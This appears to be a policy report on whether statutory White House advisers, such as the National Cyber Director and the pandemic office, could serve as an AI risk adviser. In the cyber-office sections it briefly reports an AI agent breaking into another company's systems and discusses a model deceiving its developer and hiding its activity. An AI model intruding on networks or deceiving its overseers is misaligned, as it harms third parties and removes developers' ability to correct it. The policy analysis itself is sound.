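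That evidence is suggestive, but it cannot separate the law's effect from that of Obama's own interest. He had named nuclear proliferation among his top priorities in an interview before taking office, and Bunn was also urging a White House appointment. An older provision is another reason not to give the 2007 law much credit. Under the U.S. Code's *National coordinator on nonproliferation*, the President "shall designate" someone in the Executive Office to advise on the spread of WMD and chair an NSC committee on it, with no Senate vote. Any president could have met that duty quickly, yet in 2008 the Graham-Talent commission still found nobody in charge of the problem.

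The first reading explains more. The law probably influenced how the White House described Samore's job, and may have hurried the choice a little, but Obama would very likely have appointed somebody anyway. The law secured none of the features that a president would not adopt voluntarily, such as Senate confirmation, annual reports and a focus on a single subject.

Barrett's bill relies on the same features, and it needs six confirmed officials where section 1841 needed two. If Congress passed it against the President's wishes, the President could leave all six posts empty and give an aide the title of AI coordinator. The aide's job description could repeat the bill's words about a principal adviser, but the bill would not require the aide to testify to Congress.

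## The National Cyber Director

Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in 2021, and both Joe Biden and Donald Trump have filled it, whereas Bush and Obama left the WMD coordinator's office empty. The director is a Senate-confirmed principal adviser inside the Executive Office of the President, as Barrett's AI representative would be. In 2026 the director also had to deal with AI models that could break into computer networks, so the office's record is the closest existing trial of a statutory adviser on AI.

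### From a White House aide to a legal post

According to *AI Cyber Risks Are Testing the Office Built to Coordinate Them* (Frazier 2026), George W. Bush put one White House official in charge of coordinating cyber policy, and Barack Obama kept the arrangement. No law required the post, and in May 2018 John Bolton, Trump's new National Security Adviser, abolished it and merged the NSC's health security unit into another office. The White House argued that the NSC's senior directors could do the coordinator's work without an extra layer above them.

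The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a panel of legislators, officials and outside experts that Congress had set up to recommend a cyber strategy, disagreed. In March 2020 it proposed a director whom the Senate would confirm. Its commissioners put this proposal first in testimony that House Oversight Democrats published. They wanted the director to work with departments on both writing and carrying out policy. Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat who championed the idea in the House, said the director needed "policy and budgetary authority to reach across government". That September the Government Accountability Office reported that since Bolton's change it was unclear who was responsible for carrying out the national cyber strategy. It suggested that Congress consider designating an official by law.

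Congress created the post of National Cyber Director in section 1752 of the same January 2021 defence act that contained the National AI Initiative Act. Trump vetoed the act, but his stated reasons were mainly the legal immunity of internet platforms and the renaming of military bases, so the vote to override him was not really about the director.

### What section 1752 provides

The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* now sets out the director's duties. The first is to be the President's principal adviser on cybersecurity policy and strategy, but only as they relate to the coordination of certain listed matters. This is narrower than the role of the FEMA Administrator, who advises on "all matters" of emergency management. The list includes "emerging technology" that may strengthen or weaken the country's cybersecurity, which plainly covers AI that can find or exploit software flaws.

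The director must also offer advice to the National Security Council, the Homeland Security Council and their staffs, "for their consideration". The WMD coordinator had no such duty, and apparently Barrett's bill doesn't include one either. But the President still decides whether the director attends NSC meetings.

Langevin did not get the budgetary authority he wanted. The director reviews departments' yearly budget proposals and advises their heads whether the proposals fit the national strategy. A head who disagrees can send the proposal on unchanged, and the section does not require anyone to tell the President about the disagreement.

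The reporting duties are firmer. Each year the director must report to the President, the National Security Adviser and Congress on the state of the country's defences and how well the strategy is working. A separate annual report to Congress covers cybersecurity threats, including new technologies that may affect national security or the economy, and a director could hardly write it in 2026 without discussing AI.

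The law's limit of 75 staff applies only to people the director hires outside the normal civil service rules. The director may hire others under those rules. Since December 2021, the director has also been able to borrow officials from other agencies for up to three years without paying for them, if the agencies agree.

The limits on authority over other agencies are much stricter. The director may not interfere with or direct a criminal investigation, a military operation, diplomacy or intelligence work, and nothing in the section changes the powers of any department head. The director serves at the President's pleasure. The section sets no deadline for a nomination and, unlike the FEMA clause, requires no experience in the subject.

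DeBacker (2021), in *How the President Can Shape the Role and Oversight*, concluded that the director has no independent legal authority beyond hiring staff. He also pointed out that Senate confirmation, besides adding scrutiny, lets a president delegate presidential powers to an official. Presidents can also delegate these powers to department and agency heads, but usually not to ordinary White House aides. Biden could have authorised the director to use emergency economic powers to require companies to report foreign cyberattacks, or to obtain information from them under the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry. A president could delegate the same powers to a Senate-confirmed AI adviser, but could not have delegated them to David Sacks solely as Special Advisor.

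Confirmation gave Congress less than it might have expected. DeBacker argued that because the office only advises and assists, the executive branch would shield it much as it shields the NSC staff. The executive branch would tell committees to seek information from the departments first, and would treat the office as exempt from Freedom of Information Act requests. The annual reports are therefore a more dependable source for Congress than the director's files.

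### Three directors and the gaps between them

| Director | Senate confirmation | Departure | Time without a confirmed director beforehand | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Inglis | June 2021 | February 2023 | Over 5 months from the law's passage | Former deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA); Solarium commissioner |
| Harry Coker | December 2023 | January 2025 | 10 months | Former executive director of the NSA; Central Intelligence Agency |
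| Sean Cairncross | August 2025 | November 2026 | Over 6 months | Republican National Committee; head of a foreign aid agency |
| Kirsten Davies (nominee) | Pending | None | Since November 2026 | Pentagon chief information officer; corporate security chief |

The country had no confirmed director for about 22 of the 70 months between the law's passage and Cairncross's departure. During the first gap, in May 2021, a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the main fuel line to the East Coast. Biden had chosen Inglis by then, but the Senate had not yet voted on his nomination.

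The office was also slow to grow beyond one person. Congress created it without funding, and it had only $250,000 by August 2021, according to *United States National Cyber Director*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki. That November, Congress provided $21 million in its infrastructure act. The White House's *Office of the National Cyber Director Announces Senior Leadership* (2022) named several of Inglis's deputies sixteen months after the law creating the office passed.

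The office's funding has gradually fallen since. It had about $21.7 million in fiscal 2025. For 2026, Trump requested $20 million, and the Senate's appropriations draft matched that, MeriTalk reported. The House proposed $18.1 million. For 2027, Trump asked for a further cut of $3 million while keeping 85 full-time staff, according to Frazier. Horizon put the actual number in June 2026 at "a few dozen", so many of the 85 positions may be unfilled.

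The office's main products are its strategies. Under Biden it published a national cybersecurity strategy in March 2023 and a plan for training cyber workers that July. In early 2024 the Government Accountability Office reviewed the cybersecurity strategy and found that it had most of what the agency looks for in a national strategy, but lacked cost estimates and ways to measure whether the work was achieving results. Those omissions matter because the office's legal duties include assessing cost-effectiveness.

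The Trump administration released its Cyber Strategy for America on 6 March 2026. Cairncross said it was meant to put attackers on the defensive. A Council on Foreign Relations expert noted that the strategy did not name China, Iran, North Korea or Russia (Capelouto, 2026, *White House cyber director says more digital executive orders coming 'soon'*).

### Two cyber advisers in one White House

Section 1752 did not require the President to close the NSC's own cyber staff, and Biden enlarged it. Before choosing a director, he made Anne Neuberger deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, a job that needed no Senate vote. She spoke for the White House during the Colonial Pipeline attack. Biden's executive order on cybersecurity, issued the same month, left the director's role undecided until the new office was running.

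After Inglis arrived, the two offices roughly divided responsibility for cybersecurity. Neuberger's team took most of the international work, offensive operations and crises, while Inglis's office took strategy, budgets and defence at home. Biographies published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce show that Robert Knake, who helped set the new office's priorities, had earlier written cyber policy on the NSC staff. They also list Steve Kelly as the NSC's own senior director for cybersecurity and emerging technology. An agency with a question about AI and hacking could have taken it to either office.

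Biden could settle such questions case by case because, as DeBacker described it, the executive branch holds that Congress can name an adviser but cannot make the President consult that person or stop consulting others. Neuberger was a deputy to the National Security Adviser, who controls the NSC's agenda, and the director had nothing comparable.

The office gained power relative to the NSC under Trump. Experts quoted in The Record's *White House cyber director's office set for more power under Trump* expected Cairncross's office to finally lead on cyber policy, as Congress had intended. According to Horizon's account of the June 2026 AI order, the office led much of the drafting and the NSC's cyber staff had no central role. The office instead faced competition from the Treasury.

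### The office and the AI order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in computer systems that the company would not release it to the public. The director's office led the first calls with technology and security companies about what to do, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Congress had intended the office to do this kind of coordination. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, had little influence.

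But according to a Politico report that Frazier cites, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly on risks to banks and critical infrastructure, and pressed for executive action himself. This is consistent with Horizon's account, since an office can draft an order that someone else wanted more. Still, it means that the official pushing hardest for action on the first serious AI danger in the director's own field was a cabinet secretary with no statutory duty to advise on cyber policy.

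When Trump cancelled the signing in May, neither Cairncross nor Bessent knew in advance. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, attributed the cancellation to overnight pressure from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Although Cairncross was the President's principal adviser on cybersecurity, he had no legal right to be consulted, or even told, before the President changed his mind on a cybersecurity order.

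The final order also gave Cairncross little authority. The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks, with the director involved in four and leading none. When the NSA designates a covered frontier model, the director is only one of the officials it consults.

Meanwhile the office was losing people. Alexandra Seymour, a senior policy official who had advised a Senate committee on AI, was about to leave in May, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top White House cyber policy official to soon depart* (2026). Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, left in June and joined OpenAI in October. Government Executive (2026) reported a significant decline in morale, which people inside and outside government partly blamed on the office's handling of AI and cyber issues. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026) reported that Cairncross filled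 a senior policy post by borrowing Steve Casapulla from CISA. The power to borrow staff is useful, but CISA had also lost about a third of its workforce in a year.

At his confirmation hearing, Cairncross acknowledged that he had no technical background in cyber and pointed instead to his experience in organisations that hackers had attacked. Inglis supported him, and the Senate confirmed him by a wide margin. A legal requirement for relevant experience might have made senators examine his background more closely, though judging by the FEMA hearings, the effect would probably have been small.

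His views on AI were also close to the industry's. *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026) reports that on 1 October he warned that once government enters the field directly, it tends to "adjust the dials" and finds it hard to stop. He also said that work on monitoring AI systems had improved by an order of magnitude since July, when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face. He may have been right on both points, but an adviser's reassurance is harder to judge when the adviser cannot easily check it, and he had lost staff who could have helped.

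### Clayton's third job

Cairncross left on 19 November 2026. Isenstadt and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described the departure as amicable and wrote that he wanted to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took over the Senate in January. *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, instead cites a person familiar with the change, who said that Trump supported firing Cairncross because he lacked the credentials for the job, and that replacing him was one of the first tasks of Stephen Miller, the new White House Chief of Staff. The timing favours the second account, because a string of outages had just hit airlines, banks and federal agencies, some of them after hurried repairs to software flaws that AI had found, and the administration was being criticised for explaining them badly.

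Trump first named Kirsten Davies as acting director. She had run security for large companies, including Unilever, before becoming the Pentagon's chief information officer. Industry and government officials liked the choice so much that Trump decided to nominate her for the permanent post (Matishak, 2026, *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*). But under federal rules she could not run the office while the Senate considered her nomination. On 23 November the White House told MeriTalk that Jay Clayton would be acting director and Davies his senior adviser (*Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). Trump sent her nomination to the Senate a week later.

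Clayton is now Director of National Intelligence, chair of the Super Intelligence Force and acting National Cyber Director. The limits Congress placed on other posts do not prevent this. The cyber office is not an intelligence agency, so the DNI may run it, and section 1752, unlike the WMD law, does not ban holding other federal posts.

The arrangement has an unintended benefit for advice on AI. The intelligence and cybersecurity clauses together cover most foreign threats and most AI-assisted hacking, so one official currently has a statutory duty to advise the President on a large share of AI dangers. The President has also instructed him to look at the rest. The arrangement will probably end when the Senate confirms Davies. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reports that, according to a senior official, Clayton intends to serve only until then.

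The arrangement would take up still more of his time and deprive the President of a second opinion. If the intelligence agencies and the cyber office disagreed about a model, the same man would have to resolve the disagreement before the President heard of it. A former senior cyber official complained to Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place".

### Whether the office could take on AI risk

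The simplest way for Congress to designate an AI adviser might be to give the job to the National Cyber Director. The director already has an adviser clause, a duty to advise the NSC and a reporting duty that extends to new technology, and can receive delegated powers. Trump could assign the job even faster by memorandum, since section 1752 makes the director responsible for "such other functions as the President may direct", though the next president could withdraw it.

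The National Cyber Director's job already covers much of AI risk. OpenAI's agent broke into another company's systems, and the Director's duties on cyberattacks apply whether a person or a machine was responsible. The law's definition of a major cyberattack includes a significant theft of trade secrets for competitive advantage, so it probably covers a rival's theft of a model's weights.

The definitions also limit the director's role. They describe cybersecurity as protecting information systems from intrusion, detecting intrusions and recovering from them. Some AI risks need not involve an intrusion, such as a model helping someone make a pathogen, a foreign laboratory pulling ahead of American ones, or an army relying on a model that makes bad decisions. Loss of control inside a company is the hardest case. If the system breaks into another network, the director clearly has a role. If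 it only deceives its developer and hides what it is doing on the developer's own machines, a lawyer could argue that it has breached the company's security policies, which the law defining "incident" mentions. That is a weak basis for a warning to the President, and a director busy with other work could reasonably decide that the law does not cover the case.

Congress could add AI risk to the list of matters on which the director advises, but finding qualified staff would be harder. Much of the government's expertise on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons is in the national laboratories and the agencies that deal with those weapons. The director could borrow specialists only from agencies willing to lend them, and would have to compete with AI companies for anyone who understood frontier models. The companies tend to win that competition, as they did when Lind moved to OpenAI.

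Cyber incidents would also draw the director's attention away from AI risks. Cyberattacks and outages happen every week, and the director has to respond to the serious ones, while evidence that models are getting harder to control might build up slowly over a year. In the weeks around the November outages, any director would have put the airlines first and postponed work on the slower danger. Specialists had the same worry about Samore's broad portfolio.

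Frazier would strengthen the office by copying the law on the US Trade Representative. The State Department led trade talks until 1962, when Congress created a separate trade post because it worried that foreign policy goals were shaping the talks. Congress later added an adviser clause and gave the holder "primary responsibility" for trade policy. Frazier would give the cyber director primary responsibility for national cyber strategy and "lead responsibility" for the response to emerging cyber risks. In the spring of 2026, that might have given Cairncross a better claim to lead than Bessent had, but it would not have made him move faster. People who feared the models were dangerous might have been worse off if the Treasury had deferred to him.

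On this evidence, the office is a sensible place to put legal responsibility for AI-assisted hacking, which it already has, but a poor one for pathogens and loss of control unless Congress adds money, specialists and a right to see test results. Section 1752 does not settle whether the director is responsible for a model that deceives its developer, so senators could ask Davies at her confirmation hearing whether she would consider that her responsibility.

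## The White House pandemic office

Congress has created a statutory adviser on pandemics, as it did on cybersecurity with the National Cyber Director. A law of December 2022 established a director of pandemic policy in the Executive Office of the President, to serve as principal adviser to the president and sit on the NSC. Until then, presidents had relied on a unit of the NSC staff that they could open, merge or close as they liked. Neither arrangement kept an adviser in place. Trump left the director's post empty for more than seventeen months from January 2025, and it may be empty again now.

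### A unit on the NSC staff

Barack Obama's White House set up the office in 2016, after an Ebola epidemic in West Africa had killed thousands of people. Beth Cameron, a civil servant, headed it and described its work in the Washington Post's *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (2020). Her team was meant to be a "smoke alarm" that watched outbreaks around the world and alerted senior officials early. It reported to a response coordinator on the NSC staff, to the National Security Adviser and to the Homeland Security Adviser. Shortly before Trump first took office, the team was following a rise in human cases of a deadly bird flu in China.

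No law required the White House to keep the unit, but Trump's advisers initially did, and Cameron briefed them in person. When she left in March 2017, Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer took over. In May 2018, the White House merged the unit with two others, one covering arms control and nonproliferation and the other WMD terrorism, under a single senior director. That month, John Bolton also abolished the cyber coordinator's post. COVID-19 reached the United States less than two years later.

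### Whether the merger slowed the response to COVID-19

In her March 2020 article, Cameron blamed the loss of the office for part of the government's "sluggish" response. She argued that the White House lost valuable time because it had no clear structure for overseeing the work when the virus appeared. She thought a dedicated office would have pressed the agencies on testing and on shortages of protective equipment. Trump had just given an address that covered travel bans and the economy but included little about public health, and she thought such an office would have pushed for more.

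Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate for a year, replied three days later in *No, the White House didn’t ‘dissolve’ its pandemic response office* (Morrison, 2020). He wrote that the three subjects overlapped and that combining the specialists had, if anything, made them stronger. His team had drafted the 2018 National Biodefense Strategy and an order on flu vaccines, and had coordinated the American response to an Ebola outbreak in Congo. He said the NSC staff had quadrupled since the Clinton years, to nearly 400 people, and needed cutting, but that the cuts after he left had spared the biodefence staff. His successor still held the post, so a White House official was in charge of the subject when the virus arrived. Bolton, who had overseen the merger, praised the article, according to Above the Law (2020), a legal news site that harshly criticised both men.

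Cameron and Morrison agree on more than their headlines suggest. Cameron accepted that biological experts remained in the White House. She wrote that it was impossible to assess the decision's full impact, and she did not know whether the White House had meant to downgrade the subject or only to shrink the staff. An Outside the Beltway blogger who had called the merger "monumentally stupid" in 2018 later wrote *NSC Pandemic Office Wasn't Shuttered, Just Consolidated*, feeling obliged to draw readers' attention to Morrison's side.

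The real disagreement is about how much priority disease received. Before the merger, one senior director worked on disease full time. Afterwards, the senior director also covered arms control and WMD terrorism. Cameron is more convincing on this point, although Morrison's list shows that his staff did not neglect biology in 2018 and 2019. It is much harder to say whether the merger made the pandemic worse. Her examples from 2020 concern tests and equipment, which a White House official could have demanded but not supplied. She does not cite a warning that the merged directorate missed or failed to pass upward, which would be stronger evidence. The merger probably reduced the attention given to disease, but nobody has shown that it slowed the response.

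Joe Biden restored the office in 2021. Brown School of Public Health's *Beth Cameron, PhD* lists Cameron as its senior director under both Obama and Biden. By 2021, three presidents had changed the arrangement without asking anyone outside the White House, and two former officials had argued in a national newspaper about whether the office had ever closed.

### What the 2022 law requires

Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act with support from both parties, as part of a much larger spending law that took effect on 29 December 2022. The act created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The U.S. Code defines the director's main function as giving advice within the Executive Office of the President. The director is the principal adviser on "all matters" of pandemic preparedness and response policy, and must also make recommendations on other biological threats that may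 affect national security. A pathogen made with the help of an AI model would be such a threat, so the United States has a statutory adviser on that one AI danger whenever someone holds the post.

On paper, the director has more say over other agencies than the National Cyber Director does. The director gives department heads "strategic direction", chairs a working group of departments on biosecurity, and co-chairs with the Health Secretary the body that plans the government's vaccines and treatments. After an exercise or outbreak, the director must ensure, as far as feasible, that agencies act on the lessons. The director's right to information is weaker, because the law authorises agencies to provide whatever the director thinks necessary but does not oblige them to.

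The President alone appoints the director. Everyone else whom Congress has placed on the NSC by law was either elected or confirmed by the Senate. A president can therefore fill the post in a day, avoiding the delays that occurred at FEMA and the cyber office. But senators never question the appointee, and the law sets no qualifications for the job.

The law sets no minimum staff for the office. The director may hire up to 25 employees and may borrow others if their agencies agree. The President may add up to two associate directors.

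The director must produce two recurring reports. The first covers the biological threats of the next five years and goes to the President and, as far as practicable, to the public. It was due within the office's first year and must be revised at least every five years. The second reviews how well prepared the government is and goes to the President and one health committee in each chamber of Congress. It was first due by the end of June 2024 and is due every two years after that.

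### The first director

Biden took almost seven months to open the office. On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that Paul Friedrichs, a physician and retired major general, would lead it from 7 August, and that it would take over from the White House teams on COVID-19 and mpox, according to the American Hospital Association's *White House creates pandemic preparedness office* (2023). Friedrichs was running the restored NSC unit at the time, according to AABB (2023), an association for blood banks and transfusion medicine. Biden could appoint his own aide directly to the statutory job because it did not require Senate confirmation, unlike the WMD post under Obama.

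The office grew to 15 employees in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. Nikki Romanik, its former deputy director, said in Think Global Health's *White House Empties Office for U.S. Pandemic Policy* that the team had more than 20 experts. She may have been counting people on loan from other agencies.

Romanik credits the office with leading the domestic response to Marburg virus, bird flu and a new strain of mpox. It also surveyed government-wide spending on vaccines, tests and treatments to find gaps. When bird flu spread through dairy herds in 2024, the office worked with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to keep milk safe, TIME reported. Romanik was judging her own work, but former officials who spoke to NOTUS also remembered the office as good at finishing policy on biological threats. Its staff spent much of their time on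 a playbook for responding to outbreaks.

In April 2024 Trump told TIME that he would disband the office if he won, calling it "a way of giving out pork". Only Congress could repeal the law, but he could achieve most of what he wanted by leaving the post unfilled.

### The office empties

Six of the office's staff were still there when Trump returned in January 2025. He appointed no director, and all six had left by the end of June. They handed their playbook to the NSC staff as the office wound down.

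For months, many people thought the post was filled. In February, several outlets reported that Trump had chosen Gerald Parker, a former commander of the Army's institute for infectious disease research. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns* (2025) later described "palpable relief" among specialists at the news. In fact, as Romanik explained, Parker had become senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response on the NSC staff. The principal adviser clause did not cover that job, and the job did not include the seat on the council. The mistaken reports probably spared the White House some pressure, because the people most likely to complain believed a well-qualified man was in charge.

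Parker resigned in July 2025 after roughly six months, according to a STAT summary that Talking Points Memo quoted. Romanik wrote in August that no senior White House official was now responsible for pandemics or biosecurity. The office that Congress had created to be more durable was then empty, as was the unit that Bolton had merged and Biden had restored.

A White House spokesperson told NOTUS in July 2026 that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions" with the agencies. That may be a workable way to coordinate departments, but the spokesperson named no one whose job was to warn the President. Trump could ask Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the Health Secretary. Kennedy has his own statutory adviser, an assistant secretary for preparedness who needs Senate confirmation, but that official's duty is to advise the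 Secretary. *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government*, a list kept by the health policy research organisation KFF, names a principal deputy in that office but no assistant secretary.

The vacancy coincided with a record measles outbreak, hantavirus on a cruise ship and a very large Ebola outbreak in Congo. Public health experts criticised the government's responses as slow or inadequate. As in 2020, it is hard to prove that a director would have improved them.

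The effect on policy is a little easier to trace. In 2025 Trump ordered the White House science office to rewrite the rules for research that could make pathogens more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. The rules had still not appeared in July 2026, and a former official blamed turnover among the people handling the subject at the NSC and the science office. Trump's June 2026 order on AI security, whose tests for frontier models cover only cybersecurity, also came out during the vacancy. A pandemic director might not have persuaded Trump to add biology, but would have been responsible for raising it.

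### A director on loan

In early July 2026 the White House put Sara Brenner in charge of the office. Brenner, a preventive medicine physician, had been the second most senior official at the FDA before becoming Kennedy's senior counselor that spring. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC staff as director of bioresponse. Former officials praised their experience but doubted that two people could do the work, and one former official told NOTUS that nobody could run the office "as an army of one".

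Brenner's legal position was doubtful. The law calls for a director appointed by the President, but the White House described her as "on detail from HHS", or on loan from the Department of Health and Human Services. KFF, which had marked the post vacant in June, listed her as director in November. If Trump never formally appointed her, a lawyer could argue that she led the office without being its director, and that the adviser clause and the NSC seat did not apply to her. Cameron Hamilton's position as temporary head of FEMA raised the same problem.

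Brenner was also senior counselor to Kennedy, a cabinet secretary whose department the director has to assess. The administration had cut staff at the health agencies and cancelled research on new vaccines, and a frank adviser might have had to tell the President that this left the country less ready. Brenner was badly placed to do so. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reported in *Kennedy appoints ‘MAHA mom’ to top FDA post* that she had publicly questioned COVID-19 vaccines. She had plenty of medical experience, so a rule requiring it would not have excluded her. A rule against holding another federal post, like the one in the WMD law, would have made her choose between the two jobs.

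CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner* reported that the administration made Brenner acting head of the FDA on 30 November. It is unclear whether she still leads the pandemic office. She could legally do both, but running the FDA is more than a full-time job. Including her five months, the office has had a leader for about 22 of the 47 months since Congress created it.

### Why the law did not keep an adviser in place

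The law places almost every duty on the director, who must advise the President, chair the working group and write the reports. When the post is vacant, nobody is breaching those duties. The President's part is a single phrase, under which the office "shall be headed by" a director whom the President appoints. Romanik called maintaining the office a legal obligation, which is a fair reading. But the law sets no deadline for the appointment, so a president who does not want a director can always claim to still be looking for one.

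Unlike the WMD law, the law creating the office provides no substitute for the director. Even the associate directors are optional, and the law does not say who takes over when the director leaves. General limits on temporary officials protect the Senate's right to vote on nominees, so they do not cover the director, who does not need Senate confirmation. An acting FDA commissioner, by contrast, can typically serve only 210 days without a nomination, according to CIDRAP.

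The law also gives no one the power to enforce it. It authorizes no one to sue, sets no penalty, and does not make other White House funding depend on filling the post. Anyone who sued would have to show a personal injury from the vacancy and persuade a judge to order a president to make an appointment, and the Constitution makes both difficult. Even a victory might achieve little, since Trump could appoint anyone he liked, provide no staff and never ask for advice.

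American Oversight (2026), a watchdog group that uses public records law, took a more modest approach in July. It asked the office and the health department for pandemic plans, records of meetings between agencies, Brenner's messages about new disease threats and the paperwork on her appointment. Such requests can force the release of documents, though they can't make the White House appoint an adviser. The White House may also claim that the office is exempt from them, as DeBacker expected it to for the cyber director's office. The health department can't make that claim, so records from Brenner's other job there may reveal more about her White House work.

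The statute made the vacancy much harder to dispute. In 2018 the White House could say that it had only consolidated a unit, and even critics came to accept part of that argument. In 2025 the office existed in law but had no director or staff, and KFF listed it as "Vacant". The law also let Trump fill the post in July 2026 without new legislation. But the White House said that it had brought Brenner in because of the outbreaks, which is late for an adviser who is supposed to give early warning. A president who treated an AI post the same way would fill it after the first serious incident.

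Congress can apply more pressure than a watchdog group can, though the Senate gave up its most obvious means when it agreed to a director without a confirmation vote. Lawmakers can hold up the President's other nominees, or put a deadline for appointing a director into a spending bill that the President needs. They can also take the more routine step of asking about the office's reports. The second review of preparedness was due at the end of June 2026, when the office had had no staff for a year. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and the new chairs of the two health committees could begin by asking who will write the review.

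## Israel's National Security Staff Law

Outsiders can rarely find out whether an American president listens to an official adviser. Israel offers better evidence because its State Comptroller, who audits the government, can examine the prime minister's office and the secret services. In 2008 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, passed a law that gives the prime minister a National Security Staff, whose head serves as national security adviser. The Comptroller has checked more than once whether prime ministers use the staff as the law intends.

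### A council that prime ministers bypassed

The staff began as a National Security Council, which the government set up by its own decision in March 1999. According to Powerbase's wiki page *National Security Council (Israel)*, five people had led it by the end of 2003, two of them only as acting heads. A Comptroller's audit in 2006 found that prime ministers had left the council out of the main security decisions of the period, including the withdrawals from Lebanon and Gaza and the defence budgets. They preferred "kitchenettes", small circles of people they trusted.

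That summer Israel had fought a war in Lebanon that many Israelis thought their leaders had handled badly. The government appointed a commission under retired Supreme Court judge Eliyahu Winograd, which found that ministers had discussed the war without examining alternatives or their consequences, and recommended strengthening the council. A second team, under former army chief Amnon Lipkin-Shahak, worked out how to do so, and the Knesset passed the law in July 2008.

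In *The National Security Staff*, Even (2009), an early critic of the law, argued that Israel had not needed it. A 2001 law already required the government to have a team of national security advisers, and a government decision of October 2007 had set out most of the same duties. The Comptroller had blamed the council's weakness on the gap between the existing rules and what prime ministers did. Even (2009) suspected that the government mainly wanted to be seen to act after the Winograd report.

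### What the law requires

The staff works for both the prime minister and the government as a whole. In Israel ministers decide collectively on security, and the prime minister has one vote among them, so an adviser has to reach more than one person. The law, which Even sets out in English, gives the staff these main duties:

- to prepare the discussions of the government and its committees on foreign and security affairs, present the alternatives and recommend one of them with reasons
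- to propose an agenda for the ministerial committee on national security, usually called the security cabinet
- to follow up whether ministries carry out the decisions
- to present an assessment of Israel's diplomatic and security situation to the security cabinet at least once a year
- to prepare the prime minister for discussions of the defence and foreign affairs budgets
- to assess the country's security concept, its basic doctrine of defence, and propose updates
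- to run a national crisis management centre

The head may call meetings and decide how senior the representatives of the army, the police, the secret services and the ministries must be. The representatives must attend unless the head accepts that they cannot. Section 1841 did not expressly give the American coordinator on weapons of mass destruction such power. The head is also supposed to receive all the information the job requires and be invited to government discussions.

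The Winograd commission had also wanted the staff to combine the agencies' intelligence assessments into one. The Knesset instead followed the Lipkin-Shahak team and left this task out of the law. That was the right choice in Even's view, because the staff would have needed a large research department for the task. But as a result, the staff depends on what the agencies tell it.

The head of the National Security Staff reports directly to the prime minister, who runs the staff. The prime minister also decides how the head works with other officials in the prime minister's office, and so can appoint a rival adviser there. The staff presents some of its work to ministers only if the prime minister agrees. The law sets no penalty for ignoring these provisions.

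According to Even, these provisions put the head in an awkward position, because a prime minister will not confide in an adviser who may have to report the same matter to rival ministers or to the Knesset. He preferred to let the head serve both the prime minister and the government, with a guaranteed right to present the staff's findings to ministers whatever the prime minister thought of them. The head would not have to report on confidential political work for the prime minister. Israel already had a model for this in the chief of military intelligence, who may present assessments to the government that the army chief and the defence minister do not share.

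### The flotilla of May 2010

On 31 May 2010 Israeli naval commandos boarded six ships that were trying to break the blockade of the Gaza Strip. They met violent resistance on the largest, the *Mavi Marmara*, and nine passengers died. The State Comptroller of Israel's *דוח ביקורת* examines how ministers decided on the operation, and is the most detailed test of the 2008 law. Auditors worked in the prime minister's office, three ministries, the National Security Staff, the cabinet secretariat, five branches of the army and the two main secret services, the Mossad and the Shin Bet.

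They found that information about the flotilla had been building up since the beginning of the year. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and his senior ministers knew that it was larger than earlier ones and that a Turkish organisation was leading it. The defence minister, the minister for strategic affairs and the army chief asked Netanyahu to hold a joint discussion. Netanyahu made extensive diplomatic efforts to stop the ships from sailing, but he met the defence minister and the foreign minister separately, without preparatory papers or written conclusions.

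The only joint discussion of the flotilla took place on 26 May, when some of the ships were already at sea. Netanyahu called it without notice, right after a meeting on another subject. Those present belonged to an informal group of seven senior ministers, which did not include the ministers of justice and public security. At the end, Netanyahu decided to keep the ships from reaching Gaza, even if the army had to seize them. The security cabinet did not meet about the flotilla before it sailed.

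The staff had almost no part in planning for the flotilla. Netanyahu did not tell it to prepare anything, and it held its own discussion only on 12 May. When it tried to get involved, the Defence Ministry and the army did not cooperate. It also had no representative at the ministers' meeting, which the Comptroller, Micha Lindenstrauss, considered a breach of the 2008 law, according to The Jerusalem Post's *'PM didn’t include key officials in flotilla talks'*. Meanwhile, a senior official in Netanyahu's bureau was discussing the flotilla with Israel's ambassador in Washington and others. This was close to what Even had feared, that a trusted aide would do the adviser's work. The Comptroller judged the aide's efforts important but no substitute for a paper that brought everyone's views together.

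Such a paper might have covered organised resistance and alternatives to the army's plan. The army chief told the seven ministers that he had no doubt passengers would use force against his soldiers, but that the army was ready. The army had not worked out what it would do if the resistance were organised, so ministers never saw that scenario. They also saw no real alternatives to the plan. An adviser whose job was to present options could have asked for both. Lindenstrauss was careful not to claim that a better process would have led to a better result.

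The staff was capable of the work. In June 2009 the security cabinet discussed easing the restrictions on goods entering Gaza, and Netanyahu told the staff to prepare the options. It analysed them in a paper, sent the paper to the Defence Ministry, the Foreign Ministry and the Shin Bet for comment, and gave it to Netanyahu at his request. Less than a year later, the same officials, working under the same law, did almost nothing when he did not ask them to.

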